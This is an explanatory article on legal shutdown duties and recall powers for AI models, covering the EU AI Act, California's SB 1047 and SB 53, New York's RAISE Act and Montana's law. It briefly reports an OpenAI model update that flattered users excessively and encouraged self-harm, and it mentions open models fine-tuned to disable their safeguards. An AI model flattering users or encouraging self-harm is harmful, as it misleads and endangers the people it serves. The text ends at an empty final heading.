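# Shutdown requirements and recall powers in AI legislation

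## What do shutdown, withdrawal and recall mean when the product is an AI model?

Shutdown requirements and recall powers are legal rules for taking an artificial intelligence (AI) model out of use. A shutdown requirement obliges the company that trains a model (its developer) to be able to stop it. A recall power lets a public authority order a company to take back a model, or a product built on one, from the people who already have it. The European Union has enacted recall powers in its AI Act, a 2024 regulation that borrows much of its method from product safety law. California's legislature passed a shutdown requirement in SB 1047 the same year, but the governor vetoed the bill. Legislators in Washington and London have since proposed emergency powers. Authorities have seldom used such powers on the most capable models.

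The vocabulary comes from trade in physical goods, where a recall usually means returning an object to whoever made or sold it. An AI model is a set of files that can run in one place for millions of users or be stored on a million separate computers, so what it takes to stop it depends on who holds the files.

### Weights, copies and derivatives

A developer trains a model by running it on a very large number of examples and adjusting its weights, the learned numbers that determine its output for a given input. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes weights as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a neural network. In inference, which happens after training, a computer uses the weights to calculate an output from an input, such as a question. The weights do nothing unless a computer runs them, so a regulator can stop a model by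 halting inference. The files remain intact, however, and can be run again. Deleting the weights prevents a restart, provided that no other copy exists.

Many developers keep the weights to themselves and sell access to the model. It runs on the developer's servers, and users reach it through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, noted in a 2024 report that users of these hosted models submit inputs and receive outputs but cannot access the weights. Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 work this way. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights and run them on their own machines; Bengio and colleagues give Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples. Running a model takes more than its weights, and *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable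 Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) counts a model as open-weight only if the developer also supplies its architecture, its tokenizer (which splits text into units the model can process) and enough code to run it.

Anyone who holds the weights can also change them. Fine-tuning trains a model further on new data, such as text in a language missing from the original training data. Quantization stores the weights at lower numerical precision, pruning removes some of them, and merging combines several models into one. NTIA pointed out that such changes typically take far less knowledge, money and computing power than training a model from scratch. The resulting models are derivatives, a term that here also includes unmodified copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers have fine-tuned thousands of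 open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

Distillation is a harder case because the new "student" model learns by imitating an existing model's outputs and need not contain any of the original's weights. A statute that extends a shutdown duty to derivatives has to specify whether they include student models.

### Withdrawal and recall

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines withdrawal as any measure that aims to keep an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall applies to a system that has already reached deployers, the organisations and people who use it in their work. It covers any measure that aims to return the system to its provider, take it out of service, or disable its use. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name.

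Under this definition, a measure counts as a recall because of its aim, so it remains a recall even if some copies keep running. The definition also does not depend on who takes the measure. A provider that disables its own system after finding a fault is carrying out a recall, as is one that acts under an order.

The EU's general law on consumer products, *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), defines recall more narrowly than the AI Act does, as a measure aimed at the return of a product that consumers already have. The two laws define withdrawal in almost identical wording. The AI Act therefore keeps the ordinary meaning of withdrawal but expands recall to include taking a system out of service or disabling it, neither of which requires anyone to return anything. These additions make sense for software because a customer who sends back a file may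 still have a copy.

In the United States, a car manufacturer that discovers a safety defect must notify the road safety regulator, NHTSA, as well as owners, dealers and distributors, and must fix the defect free of charge. Traditionally, the owner takes the car to a dealership or repair shop (Bloomberg Law, *Over the air recalls carry legal risks for auto manufacturers*), but manufacturers now also carry out recalls by sending new software to the car. Smith (2024), in *Over-the-air updates and regulatory recalls*, calls these "virtual recalls" and argues that they are recalls in the full legal sense, because the legal duty arises from the safety defect, however easy the fix. He expects nearly every affected car to receive such a fix. The company that made a hosted model can likewise still update it, but it can't update a downloaded copy unless the new holder keeps a connection open.

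Article 3 defines recall and withdrawal for AI *systems*, and it has no matching definition for the recall of a model. The Act uses a separate term, general-purpose AI model, for a model that can do many different tasks and that others can build into their products. A chatbot with its interface and content filters is a system, and the weights inside it are a model. The Act's recitals, which Open Future (2025) reproduced in a consultation document, describe models as essential components of AI systems that are not systems on their own. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, national authorities enforce the rules for systems, while the AI Office, a part of the Commission, enforces those for general-purpose models.

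### Duties, orders and release conditions

Laws and bills in this area rely on three legal instruments, which differ in who has to act and at what moment.

A duty to hold a shutdown capability applies before anything has gone wrong. The developer must have the technical means to stop the model, and an organisation able to use them, even if no one ever orders a shutdown. In practice, the developer would need to know where the model runs, be able to cut off access there, and have some plan for the customers who depend on it. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for responding to incidents with advanced models, urged developers to strengthen their capacity to remove access to features or whole models quickly, and to limit the harm caused by the removal itself. SB 1047 would have made a shutdown capability a legal obligation.

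A public authority can order a company to act, and normally does so after finding a risk or a breach. Under *Article 79* of the EU AI Act, which is enacted law, the national market surveillance authority (the body that checks products on the market) can require a company to correct, withdraw or recall an AI system that presents a risk and breaks the Act's rules. If the company does not do enough, the authority must take its own measures. An emergency order is the same type of order, in which a government tells a particular company to restrict, suspend or stop a model. Any such order depends on the shutdown capability, and a company that has never worked out how to stop its model will probably struggle to do so in the days after an order arrives.

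A release condition applies earliest of all. The developer has to show something before it may lawfully make the model available, and an authority or an outside assessor may check the evidence. The AI Act sets such a condition for high-risk AI systems through conformity assessment, the process of demonstrating whether a system meets the Act's requirements. In principle, a legislature could base a release condition on anything, including test results, security against theft, or the developer's ability to take the release back. For open weights, the main advantage of a release condition is its timing. NTIA reasoned that because it is difficult to "un-release" weights, restricting their availability will work best for models that developers have not yet released widely.

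### One model in a data centre, a hospital and a public repository

Suppose a developer trains a model that summarises patient records. Clinics can use it as a hosted service. One hospital runs a copy on its own servers because its records must not leave the premises. The developer also publishes the weights on Hugging Face, a website where people share models. NTIA names health care as a field where running a model locally helps to protect confidential data, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says local models are also useful in places without a reliable internet connection.

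EU law treats these ways of releasing a model much alike at the time of release, but they differ when someone wants to recall the model. The law firm Freshfields lists the Commission's examples of how a developer places a general-purpose model on the market, which include providing it through an API, copying it onto a customer's own infrastructure and uploading it to a public repository.

| Form of release | Who holds the weights | "Stop supply" | "Stop use" |
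|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | The developer | The developer accepts no new customers | The developer stops running the model for existing customers |
| Installed at the hospital | The developer and the hospital | The developer delivers no further copies or updates | The hospital shuts the model down and deletes or disables its copy |
| Published weights | Anyone who has downloaded them | The developer and the hosting websites take the files down | Everyone who runs a copy or a derivative stops running it |

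For the hosted service, withdrawal and recall are nearly the same. The clinics never received anything they could keep, so supply and use end together when the developer stops serving all of them. The distinction matters only if an order shuts out new customers but lets existing ones continue. The developer can also act without stopping the whole service, by switching off one function, cutting off one group of users or going back to an older version. Casper and colleagues recount that OpenAI reverted to a previous version of GPT-4o, one of its hosted models, in spring 2025, after outside evaluation found that an April update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

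Shutting down the hospital's copy requires the hospital's cooperation, unless the contract left the developer a way to disable it remotely. "Return to the provider", the oldest meaning of recall, would achieve little, because the hospital could hand back a disk and still have the model on its servers and in its backups. A recall would have to mean taking the software out of service or disabling it. The provider and the hospital would also have to coordinate, because the provider knows about the fault, the hospital controls the machines, and doctors who have come to rely on the summaries need another way of working on the day the model stops.

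Stopping the supply of published weights means more than removing one web page, because other people may have uploaded the files elsewhere and some releases never depended on a central website. NTIA cites the French company Mistral AI, which released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a system in which users pass files directly to one another. Stopping use would mean that every holder of a copy stops, and there can be many holders. Casper and colleagues put the downloads of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b at more than 3 million a month from Hugging Face alone, although one person may download a model many times. Some holders would be hobbyists, whom Article 3 excludes from its definition of "deployer" because they use the model for personal purposes. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face also signed, concedes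 that released weights are beyond the original developer's control and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. The signatories still oppose a ban on open weights.

Stopping a model is also different from undoing what it has done. Suppose the model in the example had been leaving drug allergies out of its summaries for three months. Shutting it down would prevent more faulty summaries, but it would not correct those already in patients' files or change the prescriptions doctors wrote after reading them. Someone would have to find each affected record, which is possible only if the clinic or the hospital kept track of which summaries came from the model, and some of the harm might be irreparable by then. Similarly, returning GPT-4o to its older version changed the replies users would get, but did not undo the effects of advice they had already read and perhaps followed. Reversibility,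 meaning how far, how fast and at what cost someone can undo a release and its effects, therefore depends on more than being able to switch a model off. A hosted model may be easy to stop and still leave lasting damage, while a published model that nobody can call back may do very little harm. The AI Act's definitions of withdrawal and recall cover the supply and use of the system, but not the repair of patients' files.

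## What did California's SB 1047 require a developer to be able to shut down?

SB 1047 required the developer of a very large model to be able to stop the model's training, the model itself and its derivatives. The duty covered the model and its derivatives only where the developer controlled them, so it excluded copies that other people had downloaded. Earlier drafts set this limit differently. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) lists twelve versions of the bill between February and September 2024. None became law, because the governor vetoed the bill on September 29 (CalMatters, *SB 1047*, 2024).

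### Which models the bill covered

The enrolled version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the final text that both houses passed, applied to "covered models". A newly trained model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations, such as one multiplication) and that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began, by the developer's reasonable estimate. A fine-tuned version of a covered model counted as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Whoever did that fine-tuning became its developer, with the same duties as the original developer.

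From 2027 a state body, the Government Operations Agency, could have changed the bill's computing thresholds by regulation, but the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, a training run reaches both thresholds together. If computing power fell to half that price, a run of 10^26 operations would cost $50 million and the bill would not have covered it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on June 18, acknowledged that legislators might then have to change the cost threshold themselves. It also estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth of the threshold computing power. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, also said it targeted models that did not exist yet.

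### What a full shutdown meant

A developer had to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began the initial training of a covered model. The same deadline applied to its cybersecurity protections and its written safety and security protocol. The early deadline was necessary because a full shutdown included stopping training.

The bill did not define "promptly", although it gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide to the August text, points out that developers could also decide how to perform a shutdown. The Assembly committee expected that they could build the capability into the hardware that trains or runs a model, and would not need to put anything inside the model.

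The enrolled bill defined full shutdown as the end of operation of all of the following:

- the training of a covered model
- a covered model "controlled by a developer"
- all covered model derivatives "controlled by a developer"

The first part applied to a training run in progress. The second applied to the model itself, even if the developer used it only internally. The third closed a loophole the committee had found in an earlier draft that let a developer copy its model to different hardware and claim that the copy was an exempt derivative.

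All three parts concerned operation, so a full shutdown did not require a developer to delete the weights or take them down from a public website.

The definition of a derivative covered unmodified copies of a covered model, copies combined with other software, and copies with changes other than fine-tuning. It included only copies, so a model trained from scratch on a covered model's outputs apparently did not count. Fine-tuned copies below the threshold for a new covered model counted only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 was neither a new covered model nor a derivative. The drafters can hardly have intended this, since the *Summary* describes derivatives simply as copies or modified versions. A court might have treated such a copy as the covered model itself, but the wording was open to dispute.

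The bill also did not define "controlled", the word that determined which copies a developer had to be able to stop. The *Summary* settles only the easiest case: a developer that has released a model's weights does not control the copies other people use.

### How the definition changed between April and August

In the California Legislature's text of April 8, the developer had to be able to shut down a model only until the developer itself made a "positive safety determination" about it. To do so, it had to be able to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one, even after later modifications. One such capability was making it significantly easier to create a weapon that causes mass casualties. The developer then had to certify its reasons to a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. It could make the determination by testing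 the finished model, or before training if the new model would perform worse than one that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities. Later in April, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024) renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption".

Under the April 8 text, a full shutdown covered a model and all its copies and derivatives on every computer and storage device "within custody, control, or possession of a person", without specifying which person. Read literally, this meant a developer that published its weights had to be able to stop a copy on a stranger's laptop. Derivatives at that stage included any modified copy, no matter how much further training someone had given it.

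The California Legislature's June 5 text replaced "a person" with the developer of the original model or the operator of a computing cluster. It also excluded models licensed on standard terms that anyone could accept, as is usual for open weights, rather than at the licensor's discretion or through separate negotiation. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* describes the exclusion as a response to open-source advocates, who worried that only closed models could meet the shutdown requirement. The June 5 text also added the $100 million test and dropped a clause that had covered models with similar performance but less training. A model stopped being a derivative once someone fine-tuned it with more than 25% of the original computing power.

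The California Chamber of Commerce told the Assembly committee that the new exclusion was hard to interpret and did not go far enough. It also objected that the exemption required developers to assess a model's capabilities before training it. The committee agreed and saw little sense in exempting some of the largest models altogether, so it proposed removing the exemption. Wiener accepted the committee's amendments at the June 18 hearing, according to a CalMatters transcript, so a developer could no longer avoid the shutdown duty by certifying that its model was safe.

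The same amendments removed the language about possession and licences, limited the duty on derivatives to those "controlled by a developer", and added training runs to the definition. The committee assured open-source developers that the models they download "will not contain an immutable kill switch". Its draft defined full shutdown as stopping "any of" the three items, so a developer that could halt only a training run might have claimed to comply. It also listed "a covered model" without requiring that the developer control it. The enrolled bill changed "any of" to "all of" and limited the item on covered models to those the developer controlled. The final duty lasted longer than the one in the April text but extended to fewer copies.

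### When the developer would have to use it

The bill let the developer choose the conditions for shutting a model down and listed no events that required it. The developer's safety and security protocol had to describe in detail "the conditions under which a developer would enact a full shutdown". Under the April draft, it had to describe the conditions that would *require* one. The developer also had to follow its protocol as written. If it promised to shut its model down after a theft of the weights and then kept it running, it would have broken the law. It could revise the protocol but had to publish a redacted copy of any material change within 30 days. The state's Attorney General could ask for the full text, and from 2026 the developer had to hire an independent auditor every year.

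A separate rule might have forced a developer to act regardless of the conditions it had chosen. The rule barred developers from using a covered model, or making one available, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Critical harms were mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from certain cyberattacks or criminal conduct by an AI model; and other harms of comparable gravity. The rule made exceptions for training, reasonable evaluation and complying with the law. If such a risk became clear only after release, the developer would probably have had to stop offering the model.

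When carrying out a full shutdown, the developer had to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure would seriously damage security, the economy, public health or safety in the state. This clause was in the enrolled bill but not in the committee's June draft. If an electricity company relied on the model to balance its grid, for example, the developer might have warned the company first or begun by stopping other uses. The clause did not forbid a shutdown, set a notice period or require a backup.

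### The parallel duty on computing clusters

Many developers rent their computers, so the bill also placed a shutdown duty on anyone who operated a large computing cluster. It defined a cluster as a set of machines joined by very fast connections, suitable for training AI and capable in theory of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations.

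When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator of the computing cluster had to have written procedures for identifying the customer and assessing whether it intended to train one. The operator also had to be able to promptly shut down any resources that were training or running models "under the customer's control". This gave a second company the means to stop a model if its developer could not or would not. The April text had required this capability "in the event of an emergency", but the enrolled bill dropped that phrase and did not specify when an operator had to use the capability. It also did not require operators to consider the effect of a shutdown on critical infrastructure, although switching off a customer's machines could cause the same disruption as a shutdown by the developer.

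### A hosted model, a licensed copy and a published copy

Suppose a developer spends $200 million on computing power to train a model using 3 × 10^26 operations. It offers the model as a hosted service from rented servers. It also negotiates a licence with a bank, which runs a copy on its own machines, and later publishes the weights under a standard open licence. The table shows what the developer had to be able to stop under three versions of the bill. The duty in the April and June columns applied only while the model had no safety determination or exemption.

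| | April 8 text | June 5 text | Enrolled bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | Not named in the definition | Not named in the definition | Yes |
| Hosted model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bank's licensed copy | Yes, on a literal reading | Only if the developer or a cluster operator held the machines | Only if the developer still controlled the copy |
| Copies that strangers downloaded | Yes, on a literal reading | No | No |

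The hosted model is the simplest case under the enrolled bill. A developer that rented the servers would still have controlled the model, and the servers' owner would have needed its own way to stop the service if the servers were part of a large enough cluster.

Whether the developer controls the bank's copy depends on the contract. The developer probably controls it if the software needs a licence key that the developer can revoke, or if the developer's staff administer it remotely. It probably doesn't if the bank received the files and no one else can reach the bank's machines. "Controlled" could also be read more broadly, so that a contractual right to tell the bank to stop would be enough. No court had to choose between these readings because the bill never took effect.

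If a developer published a model's weights, it had to be able to shut down the copies it ran itself, but not copies run by others. Someone else running the model on a large rented cluster might still have lost access, because the cluster operator's duty covered any model its customer controlled, whoever had trained it. The developer also had to guard against theft of its weights and report any theft within 72 hours, but it probably didn't have to be able to shut down a stolen copy, since it would hardly have controlled that copy.

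### Enforcement and the power of the courts

The Attorney General would have enforced the bill through civil lawsuits. For violations from 2026 onwards, a developer would have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation. For the $200 million model above, the maximum penalties would have been $20 million and $60 million. These penalties applied only if the violation caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. A developer that had never built a shutdown capability might therefore have paid no penalty. Cluster operators would have faced much smaller penalties of up to $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for a later one and $10 million in total for related violations. Those penalties did not require proof of harm.

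Early versions of the bill explicitly allowed a court to order a shutdown. The April 8 text let a court order the full shutdown of a covered model, or the deletion of the model and its weights, but deletion only in response to harm or an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The June 5 text kept both remedies. For violations before 2026, however, it ruled out deletion and allowed a full shutdown only if the model presented an imminent threat to public safety.

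The August amendments removed both remedies from the bill's wording. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, describes this as a simplification that brought the bill closer to existing California law, which allows injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. The amendments also abolished the Frontier Model Division, which earlier drafts had required to issue guidance on which AI incidents might justify a state of emergency and what the governor could then order. The *Summary* lists the three duties given to the Government Operations Agency, none of which is to issue emergency guidance.

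The enrolled bill still let a court grant an injunction and "any other relief that the court deems appropriate". The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) gives the example of a court requiring a developer to reduce an unreasonable risk before continuing to distribute a model commercially. A judge could probably have ordered a developer to stop running a model on the same basis. An order to delete the weights would have been harder to obtain, because the developer's lawyers could have argued that legislators had considered and removed that remedy.

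## Why was the SB 1047 requirement opposed, and what did later state laws keep?

Most objections to SB 1047's shutdown duty came from people worried about open-weight models. Many kept objecting after June 2024, when Senator Scott Wiener agreed to limit the duty on derivatives to those "controlled by a developer". Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed the bill, apparently on other grounds. When Wiener introduced a narrower bill in 2025, a committee proposed only that developers disclose whether they could shut a model down.

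### Would developers have stopped publishing weights?

The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that includes Meta and IBM, made the technical objection in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*. It was responding to an early draft that required a developer to be able to halt a model and all its derivatives. The Alliance pointed out that developers lose control of a model once someone else downloads it, and that the bill did not explain how a shutdown switch could work after that. It reported that Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, had been downloaded more than a million times and had over 600 derivatives on Hugging Face.

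The draft exempted models that a developer could certify as lacking hazardous capabilities. The AI Alliance expected few models, if any, to qualify, because the developer had to account for capabilities that outside experts might add through fine-tuning. A developer that could neither certify its model nor recall the copies could comply only by not releasing the weights. In a June letter published by the International Center for Law & Economics (2024), a coalition called the bill a "gradual legislated phasing out" of open-source AI near the frontier.

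These critics had a strong case against the early text, and Wiener changed it. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reports that he promised to revise the shutdown requirement to meet open-source developers' concerns. The Alliance had asked legislators to limit obligations to cases where developers have control, and the June amendment did almost exactly that for the shutdown requirement.

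The objection continued after Wiener accepted the amendment. Seven weeks later, on August 6, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li predicted in a Fortune opinion article that the "kill switch will devastate the open-source community" (Li, 2024). She reasoned that programmers would hesitate to build on software if they feared that someone would delete it. She also worried about universities, where computer science students learn by studying open-weight models. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, raised the issue of kill switches too, in a letter to Wiener that the House Science Committee Democrats published.

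Wiener replied that developers had to be able to shut down only models in their possession, so the duty did not cover copies they had released as open source. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gave Li the same answer in an open letter, *Dear Fei-Fei*. The duty also did not require anyone to erase files, although Li feared deletion.

Critics had some reason to doubt this reply. Until the final text limited the duty on both the original model and its derivatives, a cautious lawyer could have asked whether the original was still covered after its developer published the weights. After that change, it is hard to see how the duty could have covered a copy on a student's computer, and the amendment largely answered Li and the AI Alliance's objection.

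Developers might still have had other reasons to keep their weights private. Lofgren expected them to stop releasing open models because the bill would hold the original developer liable when someone else misused one. Rob Sherman, a Meta executive, complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" in a letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. The joint letter from Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), which support open-source software or AI, does not mention shutdown. The organisations objected that developers would have to identify tests that could give reasonable assurance about the safety of a model and even its derivatives. They argued that the maker of a word processor cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note.

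These objections concerned the bill's rules on testing, safeguards and unreasonable risk, which applied whether or not a developer could recall its model. Limiting the shutdown duty therefore did not address them. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Wiener replied that the bill encouraged developers to reduce risks early without unduly burdening open models. He also cited the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning, above which whoever fine-tuned a model became responsible for the result.

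Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and entrepreneur, opposed the bill more generally, telling Fortune (2024) that there were sensible proposals for regulating AI but that SB 1047 was not one of them. In the same article, Wiener called it a "light touch, basic safety bill". Nobody can test either view against experience, because the bill never took effect and, according to the AI Alliance, no openly available model had reached its computing threshold when the Alliance wrote.

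### Businesses that could lose a model

Li's worry that programs would disappear had little basis for downloaded copies of a model but more for hosted models. In August 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had invested in both start-ups and open-source AI developers, warned Wiener that businesses "may suddenly lose access" if the Attorney General had a model shut down. Its letter cited the remedies then in the bill, which included fully shutting down or deleting the model.

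The control amendment could not help these businesses, because a developer still controls a model it hosts. Later amendments partly addressed the problem by removing both remedies from the bill's wording and requiring developers to consider disruption to critical infrastructure.

Neither change would have helped an ordinary business much. A start-up that ran its customer service on a hosted model could lose that service the same afternoon if someone stole the model's weights and the developer's safety protocol called for a shutdown. The bill did not entitle the start-up to notice, a replacement or compensation, and a customer service tool would hardly count as critical infrastructure.

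However, the start-up already ran much of this risk without the bill. A developer can change or retire a hosted model for commercial reasons, and only their contracts protect customers. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down quickly and to write down when they would do so. Customers who could read even part of those conditions might have been better able to plan for a shutdown. The objection was a reasonable argument for notice periods and backup arrangements, but a weaker one against requiring the ability to shut down.

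### Was the duty too vague?

Andreessen Horowitz called SB 1047 "troublingly vague" and said separately that its kill switch imposed excessive burdens on new models. The Markup (2024) reported that Y Combinator, a firm that funds and trains start-ups, and more than 130 start-up founders warned that "vague language" could "kill California tech". Most of the detailed complaints were about parts of the bill other than the kill switch. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face wanted a clearer definition of "reasonable assurance". In a letter, Meta objected to a mandate to meet standards that did not yet exist.

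Wiener defended the flexibility, arguing that the bill could keep up with a young field by referring to industry practice and to guidance from NIST, the federal standards agency, and that waiting for complete clarity would mean never legislating. His argument is fair for safety tests, whose methods were still changing, but less convincing for a shutdown, because legislators could have set a time limit or listed the kinds of copies they meant without waiting for research.

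The control amendment replaced the confusing exclusion for certain licences with a simpler phrase, but created uncertainty about whether a developer controlled a copy running at a customer's site under a negotiated contract.

Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, thought the changes had reduced the harm to open-source developers but compliance would remain a significant burden. In Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?*, he explained that these developers cannot track every change to their code or make sure an off switch still works. This is true of open release, but the final version of the requirement no longer made developers do this for copies outside their control.

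The two sides also disagreed about the cost to smaller companies. Andreessen Horowitz argued that the $100 million threshold would not protect start-ups, because several that it funded had raised more than that to train models. Marcus replied that a company able to spend $100 million on one training run is not exactly "little tech". Such a company would normally have staff who could stop its servers, so the shutdown duty was probably one of the cheaper parts of the bill to comply with if the model ran only on those servers.

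### The opposite criticism

The amendment that answered the open-source objection also left the shutdown requirement open to the criticism that it was too weak. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, offered the reassurance that the limit "exempts most open-source models" from the requirement, but those releases are the hardest to undo. A company that published its weights would therefore have had to be able to stop a smaller share of the copies than one that kept them private.

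Figures from the Assembly committee that proposed the amendment make this gap look more serious. The committee cited a leaked and possibly unreliable estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens (units of text). According to OpenAI, a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens, or about one 65-millionth of the GPT-4 estimate. The committee used the comparison to question the bill's threshold for fine-tuning, but it applies to shutdown too. Someone who downloads a model can alter its behaviour with very little data, and the final bill did not require anyone to be able to stop the altered copy unless it ran on a large rented cluster.

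One argument for the amendment is that a law gains little by ordering a company to do something impossible. The original wording would in effect have banned publishing the largest models, without legislators saying so or debating it as a ban. For published weights, the final bill relied instead on the rule against making a model available if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

That rule works only if the developer judges the risk correctly before release. A developer that underestimates a hosted model's danger can withdraw access when the mistake becomes clear, and the shutdown duty would have ensured it could. Once the weights are published, the developer has no comparable way to correct the mistake. The amendment made the duty workable by confining it mostly to models that their developers could already stop.

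### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. According to Fortune (2024), he considered the bill too broad and wanted future legislation to focus on AI in high-risk settings. He also announced that a group of researchers led by Li would propose new safeguards.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quoted part of Newsom's veto message in its analysis of Wiener's next bill. Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted." But he would not accept a solution without "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", meaning evidence about how the technology was developing.

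These reasons concern which models and uses the law should cover and how much evidence legislators should have first, not the shutdown duty. A narrower shutdown clause would probably not have saved the bill, since Newsom's complaint about breadth applied to all its obligations. The open-source campaign may still have influenced him indirectly, since he chose Li, one of the bill's best-known opponents, to help design what came next.

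She led the working group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Their final report appeared in June 2025. According to the committee's summary, it concentrated on transparency, incident reporting and which developers a law should cover.

### SB 53 and the move to disclosure

Senator Scott Wiener based SB 53 on the report. His office presented the bill as turning the voluntary safety commitments of companies such as Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law. SB 1047 would have required developers to take specified precautions, whereas SB 53 mainly required large developers to publish the precautions they took.

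The July 8, 2025 version of the new bill did not mention shutdown. It required large developers to publish a safety and security protocol explaining how they would respond to a critical safety incident, such as a harmful loss of control over a model. This requirement applied only to the extent that the developer controlled the model, a limit carried over from SB 1047.

For a hearing on July 16, the committee proposed an addition, and Wiener agreed to it. Large developers would also have to disclose in their protocols "whether the large developer has the ability to promptly shut down copies" of models that it "owned and controlled". The committee stressed that this was "a disclosure requirement only". A developer could comply by stating that it had no such ability.

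The proposal was weaker than SB 1047's duty, but it would still have had some legal force. The bill prohibited materially false statements about how a developer managed catastrophic risk, and another of the committee's amendments extended this to false statements about whether the developer followed its protocol. A company that claimed a shutdown capability it did not have could therefore have broken the law. The proposed maximum penalties ranged from $10,000 for an unknowing violation that created no serious danger to $10 million for a repeat knowing violation that did. The maximum for a first knowing violation that created serious danger was $1 million. From 2030, an independent auditor would have checked each year whether the developer was substantially complying with its protocol.

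Disclosure might also have worked by affecting developers' reputations. If one developer stated that it could stop all copies of its model within an hour and a competitor admitted that it could not, customers and journalists would have noticed. But the amendment did not require a shutdown time, a test or a description of the method, so a developer could have simply answered "yes". The developer could also have redacted details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety.

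This time the committee explicitly excluded open-weight models. It reasoned that they "cannot be fully shut down under any circumstance" because their developers no longer control them, so it applied the disclosure requirement only to developers that kept control. The committee could instead have required open-weight developers to state that their release was irreversible and explain why they had accepted that. These developers could have complied with a disclosure rule, unlike a duty to maintain a shutdown capability, though the disclosure might seem pointless to anyone who already knows that published weights can't be recalled.

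The phrase "owned and controlled" was also narrower than SB 1047's "controlled". If a bank bought a copy outright but the developer still administered it remotely, the developer might control the copy without owning it, and so might not have had to mention it.

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The act keeps SB 1047's general idea of a published incident plan by requiring large developers to publish a framework describing how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. It leaves out the duty to be able to shut a model down, and also appears to omit the later proposal to disclose that ability. A developer may include stopping the model as a response in its framework, but the act does not specifically require it to describe shutdown.

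### New York and Montana

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. The California committee compared it with SB 53 the following month and found that they shared many elements, including published safety protocols and incident reports. The New York bill allowed 72 hours to report an incident, while SB 53 then allowed 15 days, and it set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat violations. The committee did not list a shutdown duty among the differences between the two bills, although it did contrast SB 53 with SB 1047 on that point.

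Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after she and legislators agreed on changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53. The final version appears to contain no shutdown duty either. Like SB 53, it relies on developers to plan for incidents and report them.

Montana's Right to Compute Act, also from 2025, mainly limits the state's power to restrict how people own and use computing resources. For AI systems that control critical infrastructure, it also places obligations on the deployer, such as a company running a power plant, rather than on whoever trained the model. As introduced, the bill would have required the deployer to be able to disable the system's control and return the facility to human control within a reasonable time. Legislators appear to have replaced this before enactment with a duty to write a risk management policy that takes recognised standards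 into account.

The Montana draft avoided the main difficulty in SB 1047, because a plant operator can disconnect an AI system from the plant's equipment without controlling anyone else's copy of the model, whether the model is hosted or open-weight. Other copies would keep running, so the requirement would have protected the plant without taking the model out of use.

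## Which emergency shutdown powers have been proposed in Washington and London?

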